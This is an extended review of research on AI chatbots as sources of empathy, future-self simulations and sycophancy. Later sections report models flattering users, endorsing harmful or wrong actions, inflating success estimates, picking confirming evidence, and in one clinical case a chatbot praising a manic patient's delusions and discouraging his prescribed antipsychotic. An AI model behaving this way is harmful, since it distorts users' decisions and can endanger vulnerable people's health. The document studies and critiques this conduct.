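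The models may succeed partly because they express empathy in a consistent way. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues suggest in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* that models have learned a template, which includes validating people's feelings and paraphrasing what they said, and that they use it reliably. The psychologist Mark Thornton gives a similar explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026). He compares the models to a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. The crowd's average is better than most individual guesses because people's errors cancel out. Models learn from the consoling words of countless people, and their replies lack the oddities that can spoil one person's attempt.

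### Does it matter that the words come from an AI?

The instructions in the harassment experiment did not mention who had written the replies. ChatGPT users know that they are talking to a machine, which might weaken the effect of its kind words.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of believing it came from an AI or a human. Participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from either Bing Chat or another person. The researchers told them that the reply came from an AI or a human, which wasn't always true. Participants felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed that an AI had written it.

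In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people to test how they responded to replies labelled as written by a human or by an AI. An AI wrote all the replies, so only the label differed. People who thought a human had written to them found the reply more empathic and supportive, and they reported more positive and fewer negative emotions.

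In the first of these studies, the effect of the label on perceived empathy was d = 0.34. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the study with a newer model and 272 participants, who described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while a reply was supposedly being written, and rated its empathy out of 10. The average rating was 9.15 with the human label and 8.46 with the AI label (d = 0.47), so the AI label made a noticeable difference, but ratings were still very high.

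People may rate a message as less empathic if they think AI had even a small part in writing it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as more empathic if they thought a human had written it than if they thought an AI had (d = 0.27). They rated advice that supposedly came from a human and an AI together no higher than advice from an AI alone. Rubin and colleagues also found that people who suspected a human of using AI rated the reply as less empathic, although Zhao's smaller study did not clearly confirm this.

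One explanation is that people value empathy partly because the person offering it gives something up, such as an evening spent on the phone with a friend. A chatbot gives up nothing. This fits another result from Rubin and colleagues, who found that the label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. "I'm hurting with you" is hard to believe from a machine, but "Have you asked for your marked paper?" is a useful question whoever asks it.

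*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) offers some evidence that a text's words matter more than whether it is labelled as human or AI. In the first experiment, participants read advice to a friend facing a break-up. Humans wrote half of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half. The researchers told participants that the author was a human, that it was an AI, or nothing about the author. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI's advice averaged 4.02 and the human advice 3.58 (d = 0.41). The label had no significant effect.

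That last result is weaker than it seems. The AI's advice averaged 4.13 when labeled as human and 3.91 when labeled as AI, a difference that was in the usual direction and just missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The researchers also excluded 288 of the 931 participants because they couldn't correctly recall their instructions. The participants were judging advice to someone else, and a person who has just described their own break-up may care more about who is answering.

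The most realistic comparison is between AI and human replies that are both correctly labeled. In Festor and colleagues' experiment, the AI replies still scored higher, at 3.91 against 3.64. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that in Yin and colleagues' experiment, where people received replies about their own lives, AI and human replies made them feel equally heard. This tie is roughly what we would expect if the benefit of the AI's better wording is about the same size as the penalty for being an AI. A tie would still leave a chatbot user much better off than someone who gets no reply. The people who chatted in Heffner and colleagues' study presumably knew they were talking to an AI, so their happiness ratings already include any such penalty.

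Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, correctly labelled every reply as human or AI and let people choose between them. In the first three studies, participants imagined a series of situations, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, and picked a human or an AI reply each time. They picked the human one 57% to 62% of the time, but tended to feel more heard when they picked the AI. The AI's advantage was 0.84 points on a seven-point scale in the second study. The third study used human replies selected for their quality, some of them from trained crisis responders, and the advantage shrank to 0.21, which shows that it depends on which human replies the AI is compared with.

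Participants chose the source each time, so they read AI replies only when they wanted one. This may matter a great deal, because *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that only people who had chosen AI support rated it as better than human support. The favourable ratings may not apply to someone who would rather talk to a friend but opens ChatGPT because it is three in the morning.

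## How generated text changes a reader's view of the future

The kitchen-table scene in the reply to the exam candidate is set in June, so it may affect more than her mood tonight. If she can easily picture herself opening that email, passing may seem more attractive and more likely, and she may get out her tax notes tomorrow. Each of these effects can occur without the others. She could long to pass but doubt that she will, or feel so sure of passing that she studies less.

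### How imagining an event changes expectations

Psychologists use the term episodic future thinking for imagining a specific event in one's own future as if it were happening. For example, a student might imagine ringing her sister to say she passed an exam, rather than just wishing to pass.

Picturing an event seems to stir more feeling than thinking about it in words. The review *Mental Imagery* describes experiments in which picturing led to more anxiety about unpleasant scenarios, and more positive emotion about pleasant ones, than verbal thinking did. People also rate mental images as more "real" than verbal thoughts with similar content. Spatial detail may matter too. In *Selective effects of focusing on spatial details in episodic future thinking*, Hallford, Cheung and colleagues (2022) asked 54 people to imagine good events in their own future. Those whose scenes contained more spatial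 detail felt more pleasure at the prospect. A chatbot can supply such details, but the reader still has to picture the scene.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it. In an experiment Carroll published in 1978, people who had imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election were more likely to predict that candidate would win.

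*Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) tested whether repetition strengthens this effect for personal events. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random. A student might be asked to imagine a scene with a certain friend, a baseball stadium and a mobile phone. Each student imagined 90 such events, a third positive, a third negative and a third neutral. The next day they imagined half the events four times and the other half once, then rated how plausible each one was from 1 to 5.

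Repetition raised the average plausibility rating from 2.47 to 2.81 for positive events and from 2.27 to 2.77 for negative ones. Ratings for neutral events hardly changed. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to find the repeated events easier to imagine, more detailed and especially more arousing, but not more pleasant. So repetition can make both frightening and hopeful scenes seem more plausible. A chatbot that returned to the kitchen table scene in every conversation would supply that repetition.

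However, the students had no particular reason to believe or doubt these random events. People know much more about their own goals. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) had 187 students list personal goals and rate the nine most important. One group then imagined achieving each of these goals for 15 seconds, going through the set three times. A second group imagined unrelated happy events. One control group pictured neutral scenes, and another searched for rotated letters.

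Imagining success did not make it seem more likely. Both kinds of happy scene made students with more symptoms of depression feel more in control of their goals. The exam candidate's situation is closer to this experiment than to the one with the baseball stadium, because she has already failed twice.

A vividly imagined outcome could affect behaviour in two ways. Van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, explain that it can seem closer and more likely, which gives people a reason to work for it. It can also have a stronger emotional pull, which may influence people however likely they think the outcome is. *Prospective Mental Imagery in Depression* develops the emotional explanation. Picturing a run, for example, makes a person look forward to it, which makes them more motivated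 to go. If they enjoy the run, the memory makes the next one easier to picture.

*Mental imagery as a "motivational amplifier" to promote activities* (Renner, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) tested this chain with 72 volunteers. Each planned six activities for the coming week, such as doing yoga or clearing out old things. An experimenter guided a third of the volunteers through picturing each activity and its best moments. This group reported more motivation and expected more pleasure than the others. They also completed more activities than people who received plain text-message reminders, but not significantly more than people who received no reminders. It is therefore uncertain whether the imagery made people do more, because the plain reminders may have discouraged the people who received them.

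### Building a future self from a questionnaire

Researchers now use language models to generate much of what people once had to imagine about their future. The best-known example is *Future You*, a chatbot that plays the user at age 60 (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024).

The user first answers questions about their present and past, including the most important people in their life, a turning point, a low point and something they are proud of. They then describe the career, finances and family life they would like to have at 60. They also upload a photo, and an image model adds wrinkles and white hair to it.

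The software puts the answers into a template that describes the user at 60, looking back. It sends each topic, with some follow-up questions, to a language model, GPT-3.5, which writes a set of "memories". A user who hopes to teach biology in Boston might get a memory of a struggling pupil whose face lit up when they passed the class. The software joins these memories into a life story that the chatbot uses during the conversation. Speaking as the user at 60, the chatbot opens with a few messages about the dreams it had "when I was your age" and how things turned out.

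The life story in Future You adds a great deal of detail to a user's wish but no evidence that it will come true. In the template, the older self is already "successful" in the chosen career, and the rest comes from the user's own hopes. A user who hopes to teach biology will normally meet a contented retired biology teacher, regardless of the odds of becoming one, although one of the opening messages mentions that the future might be different.

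To test the system, Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 400 people aged 18 to 30 and kept 344 after exclusions. They randomly assigned participants to chat with their future self for at least ten minutes, chat with an ordinary AI assistant, answer the life questions without chatting, or only fill in the surveys before and after. The table shows the average changes on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Future You | Ordinary chatbot | Life questions only | Surveys only |
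|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | -0.68 | -0.12 | -0.04 | +0.21 |
| Negative emotion | -0.63 | -0.38 | -0.07 | +0.07 |
| Positive emotion | -0.20 | +0.01 | -0.18 | +0.05 |
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.06 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Agency | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.00 | -0.12 |
| Optimism | +0.24 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

The clearest result is for future self-continuity, which increased significantly more in the Future You group than in any of the three other groups. People who only answered the life questions gained about half as much, so some of the increase probably comes from thinking about one's life at 60 rather than from the chat.

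Anxiety fell significantly more with Future You than with the life questions or the surveys alone. The difference from the ordinary chatbot was not quite significant (p = 0.059), so part of the drop may come from chatting with any friendly AI.

People who talked to the future self did not report significantly more positive emotion or optimism than the other groups. The measure closest to hope was agency, which comes from Snyder's hope scale, and only users of the ordinary chatbot did significantly better on it than people who just took the surveys. Those who talked to the future self came away calmer and felt closer to their future selves, but were not clearly more confident about reaching their goals.

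The group sizes raise another doubt. If random assignment put about 100 people in each group, the two groups that had to answer the life questions lost about a quarter of their members (73 and 76 remained), while the other two lost almost none (103 and 92 remained). Those who stayed may have been the ones who like thinking about their future. The reported anxiety test figures also correspond to a sample of 380 people, not 344.

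### Did hope rise in the 2025 trial?

A second paper with the main title *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a later version of the system, which runs on Claude 4 instead of GPT-3.5. The researchers randomly assigned 92 adults to four groups of 23. One group met their future self as a text chatbot, another as a copy of their own voice, and a third as a moving, talking avatar. The control group talked to a chatbot with a neutral synthetic voice and a still face. The conversations lasted seven to ten minutes.

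Scores on the hope scale rose by 0.33 points in the text group and 0.37 in each of the other two, with no significant difference between formats. All three gains were significant in before-and-after comparisons, while the control group's score did not change significantly. According to the paper's introduction, hope rose "relative to neutral control".

A direct comparison of the groups does not support that statement. When Albrecht and colleagues compared final scores, adjusting for starting scores and the number of tests, hope was not significantly higher in any future-self group than in the control group.

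A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the groups differ. Suppose hope rises by 0.35 points with the future self and by 0.20 with the neutral chatbot. The first gain might be statistically significant and the second just short of it, although the future self added only 0.15 points more than the neutral chatbot. People who have just written about their goals may well score higher on a hope scale half an hour later, whoever they talk to in between.

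The trial was also too small to settle the question. The reported test results imply that individual changes in hope had a standard deviation of roughly half a point. With 23 people per group, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.45 points, and correcting for many tests lowers that chance. The future self may therefore have increased hope by a third of a point or had no effect.

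The other emotions the researchers measured, including anxiety, did not differ significantly from the control either. The advantage over an ordinary chatbot was already doubtful in the 2024 trial. The two trials suggest that a conversation with a future self may be no more calming than another conversation with an AI.

Future self-continuity again rose 0.60 to 0.76 points more than in the control group. Vividness, or how clearly people could imagine their future selves, rose 0.86 to 1.08 points more. The avatar did not significantly outperform plain text on either measure. This is encouraging for anyone who can only offer text, though a modest difference could easily go undetected with groups of 23.

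### Imagined lives and real decisions

A clearer picture of the future could affect what people choose. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were facing a decision, such as whether to go to graduate school or start work. Participants named two options, A and B. Some then talked to an avatar of themselves, 30 years older, that had chosen A, some to one that had chosen B, and some to both. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

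Of the 38 people who met both avatars, 13 changed their preference, significantly more than the 4 of 37 in the control group. Among those who met only one avatar, 7 of 38 moved towards A and 6 of 39 towards B. These shifts were significant according to the paper's abstract, but both missed the usual threshold in its results section.

Another group of 40 met a third avatar, who had taken a path that the AI proposed. For someone torn between medicine and engineering, this might be a career as a professor of bioengineering. Eight of the 40 chose the new option. In the control group, where nobody suggested an alternative to A and B, only one person moved to one. AI can therefore add an option people will consider, but the vivid life story may not be what persuaded them, since a one-line suggestion might have worked as well.

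The avatars gave people little evidence about which choice would turn out better, because the researchers designed the system to show how each option could lead to a good life. People who met both avatars heard two success stories. These may have helped them recognise what they cared about, or they may have been swayed by the more charming story. Participants valued the avatar's account of achievements and life satisfaction more than its emotional side (average ratings of 5.85 and 5.01), which fits the first explanation a little better.

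It is also unclear whether anyone acted on a changed preference, because the study ended that day. People who had changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through. The avatars did not do significantly better than ordinary thinking on future self-continuity, agency or inner conflict about the decision. Future self-continuity rose by 0.36 points in the control group and by 0.32 to 0.51 in the avatar groups.

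Van Gelder and colleagues followed behaviour for longer, though the future selves in their study did not use a language model. They randomly assigned 321 first-year students in the Netherlands to a smartphone app with a future self, a virtual reality version, or a goal-setting exercise. After three weeks, students who used the app (d = 0.49) or virtual reality (d = 0.35) could imagine their future selves more vividly than those who only set goals. The virtual reality group also achieved more of their weekly goals, but neither version improved grades or reduced self-defeating behaviour.

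### Letters from 2050

The largest experiment on generated futures was about climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) asked American parents to read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had adopted climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. A control group read a factual report. A second group read the same content as letters that GPT-4 had written in the voice of a person living in 2050. For a third group, the letters were written as if by the parent's own grown-up child, using the child's name and details.

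The letters affected feelings, expectations and actions differently. Empathy for people living in 2050 was 0.63 points higher after the stranger's letters than after the report, and 0.54 points higher after the child's letters. Parents who read letters also judged the good future as better and the bad future as worse.

Readers rated the good future as less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale after the stranger's letters and by 0.30 after the child's. Their estimates for the bad future did not change significantly. The letters also did not make them feel more hopeful about climate change.

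Support for a package of climate policies was nearly the same in all three groups. At the end, participants could give a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. Donation rates were three to four percentage points higher in the letter groups, a difference that chance could easily explain. Letters from the parents' own children did no better than those from strangers.

Powdthavee and colleagues explored why greater empathy did not lead to more support for the policies. In their statistical model, each extra point of empathy was associated with 0.52 points more support, so a 0.63-point rise in empathy should have added about 0.33 points. But among parents with the same empathy and the same answers to several other questions, those who had read a letter supported the policies 0.31 points less than those who had read the report, which almost cancels the expected increase. Something about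 the letters may have put parents off. However, the researchers did not vary empathy by itself, so the link between empathy and support may not be causal.

The drop in likelihood does not fit easily with the idea that vivid futures seem more probable. This may be because the letters did not make the future more vivid, as parents who read them did not report picturing 2050 any more clearly than parents who read the report. The researchers suggest that presenting two contrasting futures in one message may have made the good one seem less achievable. But the control group also read about both futures, so the contrast alone can't explain the difference. A detailed letter about a green 2050 may also give a sceptical parent more to disbelieve than a short summary does. The researchers did not include the likelihood analysis in their registered plan, and another experiment would need to confirm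 the result.

### Who finished the letters

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the researchers excluded everyone who had not opened and read both versions of 2050. They had recruited 3,000 parents and kept 2,422 after checks for inattention and fraud, and this further exclusion left 1,654.

This left 659 people in the control group, 515 in the stranger's-letter group and 480 in the child's-letter group. If random assignment split the 2,422 people evenly, each group started with about 807. In that case, roughly 82% of the control group read both futures, compared with 64% of the stranger's-letter group and 59% of the child's-letter group.

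The parents who finished the letters may have differed from those who finished the report, for example by being more patient or more interested in other people's stories. If so, part of the difference in empathy existed before they read anything. The exclusion could also have distorted the likelihood ratings in either direction.

Powdthavee and colleagues registered the exclusion rule in advance, so they did not choose it to improve their results, but such a rule can still make groups unequal. Comparing all 2,422 parents by assigned group would keep the groups comparable, though it would include people who never read the message. It would also measure the effect of sending people such a letter, including those who stop reading it, which is what a campaigner would want to know.

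### Generated scenes for everyday choices

Health researchers also use episodic future thinking to try to reduce delay discounting, the common tendency to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. Participants write short descriptions, known as cues, of events they look forward to, and picture these events when they face a tempting choice. According to the review *It will be worth it, in the end*, a meta-analysis found that this improves health-related choices, such as how much people eat, about as much as choices about money. But *Evaluating Future Thinking Priming Effects on Delay Discounting Among Young Adult Drinkers* reports no significant reduction in delay discounting.

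Writing good cues takes effort or a trained interviewer. *AI-Powered Episodic Future Thinking* (Ahmadi, Stuart and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4-Turbo chatbot that helps users write them. The chatbot asks the user to choose an event and say where it happens, who is there, what they are doing and how the user feels. It then turns the answers into three or four present-tense sentences, which the user can revise. It repeats this for several dates between one month and ten years ahead.

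Twenty-five adults with obesity tried the chatbot, and most rated the vividness of its cues at 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most ratings of excitement were also 4 or 5 for events ten years away, but they varied more for events in the next few months. One participant said, "It was so vivid that it gave me hope." Others found the style overwrought. One objected to a table "laden" with food, which sounded to them like the Middle Ages. Another felt that the chatbot was only elaborating on their own stories.

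The study had no control group and did not measure hope on a scale or test whether delay discounting fell. The participant's hope may have come from choosing seven good things to look forward to, in which case writing them in a notebook could have had the same effect.

Better-written cues may not work better. In *What's in a cue?*, Downey, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed 9,714 cues that 1,705 people had written in 19 earlier studies. The content of the cues did not significantly change how well they reduced delay discounting. But most of the cues were already vivid and positive, so the researchers had few dull ones for comparison. An AI might still help people who would otherwise write dull cues, but it has less to offer those who already write vivid ones.

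The hopeful content may also matter less than the practice of imagining. *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* compared 60 people who practised imagining hopeful future events with 60 who practised imagining neutral ones. Worry and negative feelings fell by a similar amount in both groups.

### The optimism users bring with them

Future You and the cue-writing chatbot both start from the user's hopes, which could be a problem if those hopes are already too optimistic. Tai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans*, found that people took a positively biased view of their personal future and that the replies of three language models matched the emotional tone of the prompts. A cheerful question about one's future would therefore tend to get a cheerful answer. The chatbot in Heffner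 and colleagues' study similarly followed its users' tone.

This evidence is thin, however. It comes from a conference poster, and the title makes a stronger claim than the abstract, where the conclusion is only that these tendencies "may reinforce unrealistic optimism". To show that they do, researchers would have to measure people's expectations before and after a chat and compare them with realistic odds.

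A chatbot can also ask users what might keep them from reaching a goal. *Future Me, a Prospection-Based Chatbot to Promote Mental Well-Being in Youth* describes a chatbot that uses GPT-3.5 to text with young people about their goals. It asks them to imagine the future they want, then to think about the obstacles and make plans of the form "if this happens, then I will do that". The exam candidate might still picture the kitchen table in June, but she would also have to mention the tax paper. She might decide that if she is too tired to study after work, she will do an hour before breakfast. In Snyder's terms, that gives her a pathway as well as a goal. Other research has found that this combination of techniques helps people reach their goals, but the two studies of Future Me examined users' experiences and did not test whether the chatbot has the same effect.

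## When encouragement becomes flattery and false hope

Suppose the exam candidate tells the chatbot that she is exhausted, that her study partner is to blame for her second failure and that she wants to try again in June. It replies: "That sounds exhausting. You're right, she let you down. And you're going to pass this time!" The chatbot has acknowledged her exhaustion, agreed that her partner is to blame and raised her estimate of success. Acknowledging her exhaustion carries little risk, because she knows how she feels and will notice if the chatbot misreads her. But her study partner may have done nothing wrong, and her chances in June depend on how well she knows tax law. The chatbot can be mistaken about both, and she may not be able to tell.

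The chatbot could have asked what happened with the study partner and still been kind. Endorsing her judgement becomes sycophancy when the praise or agreement goes beyond what the facts warrant. Promising that she will pass gives her false hope unless there is evidence she is better prepared this time.

### Siding with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful actions (such as forging a supervisor's signature) and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. They also endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of the Reddit posts, although the forum's members had voted that all 2,000 writers were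 in the wrong.

The human endorsement rate for the advice requests was 39%, and the paper reports a rate 48% higher for the models. Overall, it reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. These figures appear to be percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. They include only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model gave 885 such replies to the advice requests and 1,432 to the harmful statements, so the models often avoided giving a verdict.

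An endorsement can be hard to recognise. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to the user's genuine desire to understand the relationship.

Strangers on Reddit may also be harsher than the friends people usually ask. Meng's letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* raised questions about method and interpretation. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that no single human baseline is perfect. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because users often see chatbots as neutral.

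Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. An earlier version of their paper, released in 2025, had two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the published version has three with 2,405. In two of the three, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either sided with them or disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

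| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 | -1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | +1.53 | -1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | -0.49 |

The table shows the difference between people whose chatbot sided with them and people whose chatbot disapproved, on seven-point scales. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Preference training would therefore tend to favour flattering replies.

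A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Being told "You did nothing wrong" seems to have much the same effect whether the reply is cold or friendly, so making chatbots sound colder would probably not solve the problem.

### Flattery, neutrality and criticism

The three experiments lacked a neutral chatbot, so they can't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues note that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people who felt they were in the right after the live chat may have been correct.

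Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. In a longer study, users of the flattering chatbot were more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so these results don't refute theirs, but they do suggest that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving replies.

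*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that short conversations with agreeable chatbots led people to rate themselves as more intelligent and "better than average". The longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues casts doubt on this effect, because it found no significant increase in such ratings over three weeks, again compared with the neutral chatbot.

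Findings also differ on whether people trust flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), 1,003 people read about conflicts and rated replies at five levels, from critical to effusive. They rated neutral or mildly supportive replies highest for trust and competence, and gave lower ratings when the praise became excessive. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

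These results may be compatible, because Yu and Rau's most flattering replies glorified the user, while Cheng and colleagues' chatbot politely treated the user's behaviour as reasonable. People may recognise gushing praise as insincere but trust an endorsement that sounds balanced. The results probably also differ because Yu and Rau's participants judged replies to conflicts the researchers had supplied rather than ones they cared about.

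Recognising flattery may not be enough to resist it. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' (2026) *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people talked with a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. A banner slightly reduced their trust by warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, but the warning did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Everyone had the flattering chatbot, so the experiment does not retest the difference between flattery and criticism.

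### When praise reverses a decision

Praise can do financial damage by changing an estimate of success. Suppose a man is thinking of opening a bicycle repair shop. He will gain 200,000 if it succeeds and lose 50,000 if it fails. If p is the probability of success, then:

expected result = p × 200,000 − (1 − p) × 50,000 = 250,000 × p − 50,000

At a 10% chance of success, the expected result is a loss of 25,000, so he should keep his job. He then describes the plan to a chatbot, which calls it brilliant and says his passion will set him apart. If he now believes his chance is 30%, the formula gives an expected gain of 25,000, and he signs the lease. His real chance is still 10%, so his expected result is still a loss of 25,000, and nine out of ten such shops will lose 50,000.

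The break-even point is 20%. Praise that raised his estimate from 10% to 15% would be just as unfounded, but it would not change his decision if he followed the formula. A rise from 30% to 50% would not change it either. False hope is therefore most dangerous when it raises someone's estimate past the break-even point. If losing 50,000 would mean losing his home, he should want a better chance than 20%, because the formula gives equal weight to each unit of money lost or gained.

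### Evidence on over-optimistic advice

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested the estimates themselves. They asked 16 models about 60 invented situations in areas such as business, health and study. For each situation, they asked for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100, so the researchers calculated:

score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

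Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, and the researchers call them optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

"Optimistic" is a doubtful label, however. A model that puts success at 60% and failure at 50% scores +10, although its estimate of failure may be the one that is too high. A model that gave every venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score zero. The scores do show that a model's estimate depends on whether the question is about success or failure. GPT-5.4 scored +10, which means that its estimate of success was on average 10 points higher when the question was about success. For the bicycle shop, that could be the difference between 25% and 15%, which are on opposite sides of the break-even point.

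The inconsistency disappeared when the question stated the actual success rate. In tests of two models, adding a favourable sentence, such as one saying the founder had ten years' experience, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points. Some increase is reasonable because experience helps, but people describing their own plans are likely to include several such sentences and leave out unfavourable ones.

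Choosing what to mention can mislead people even when every statement is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, then a chatbot gave them another sequence. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", 8-10-12 would seem to confirm the guess, but 2-8-14 would disprove it.

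When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With the chatbot's default behaviour, only 5.9% did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm people's guesses. Whether the examples could prove the user wrong seems to matter more than praise, because 11.8% found the rule with a chatbot told to make them feel intelligent and correct. Similarly, if the man asks why his shop will succeed, he may get five true reasons and hear nothing about the three repair shops nearby.

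The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) describes such a loop, in which entrepreneurs' beliefs shape their questions and the answers reinforce their beliefs. It cites a study that observed this, but its warning that repeated affirmation leads to poor decisions is mostly an argument about what may happen. There is even less evidence on careers and health. No published experiment seems to have compared people's hopes with realistic odds after they asked a chatbot about their own business, career or treatment. The tests of models show that they can give misleading estimates, but not how many people act on those estimates.

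### How user and chatbot amplify each other

Beliefs can also strengthen over a long conversation. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user who is unsure which of two claims is true. She states the claim she favours. An impartial chatbot would reply with a randomly chosen piece of evidence, but a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports her view, inventing it if necessary. She takes the reply as honest evidence, updates her belief and states her view again, and the chatbot then supports that view.

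In the simulation, a piece of evidence points towards the truth 60% of the time and away from it 40% of the time. A message that supports the false claim therefore multiplies the odds she gives that claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at even odds and receives twelve more messages for the claim than against it, the odds rise to about 130 to 1, or more than 99% confidence.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Simulated users almost never became 99% confident of a false claim when the chatbot was impartial, but half of them did when it was always sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true statements only reduced the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Telling users about the sycophancy also helped only partly. The simulation shows that people can spiral into false beliefs without stupidity or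 wishful thinking, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Unlike the simulated users, real users can also ask a friend or stop chatting.

The simulated user has no emotions, but a real user's excitement might grow in a similar way. In Heffner and colleagues' chats, each side picked up about 0.35 of every extra point of positivity in the other's messages. An extra point of enthusiasm from the user would therefore add about 0.35 points to the AI's reply and 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12 points to the user's next message, and would soon fade. If each side instead answered one extra point with 1.1, the excitement would grow by 21% per exchange and be almost seven times as large after ten.

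This calculation is rough because it ignores how a person's mood carries over from one message to the next. But it suggests that excitement doesn't keep escalating in ordinary conversations. Continued escalation probably requires an unusually responsive user, such as someone entering a manic episode (a period of abnormally high mood and energy), or a chatbot that outdoes the user's enthusiasm.

### Reported delusions

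*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department after a week of euphoria. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. The episode began after he took psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine at an event. During that week, he had long, intense conversations with ChatGPT running GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

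As his claims grew in the transcript, he asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire, and the chatbot told him, "You have a billion-pound brain". When he asked what mania was, it replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding". It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed, and he initially refused it. Some of its advice was sensible, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

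Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode and that the chatbot's contribution, if any, is speculative. The patient recovered after a hospital stay that included medication, better sleep and a ban on ChatGPT, so we can't tell which of these helped. A single case like this can show what a chatbot wrote to a psychotic patient, but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

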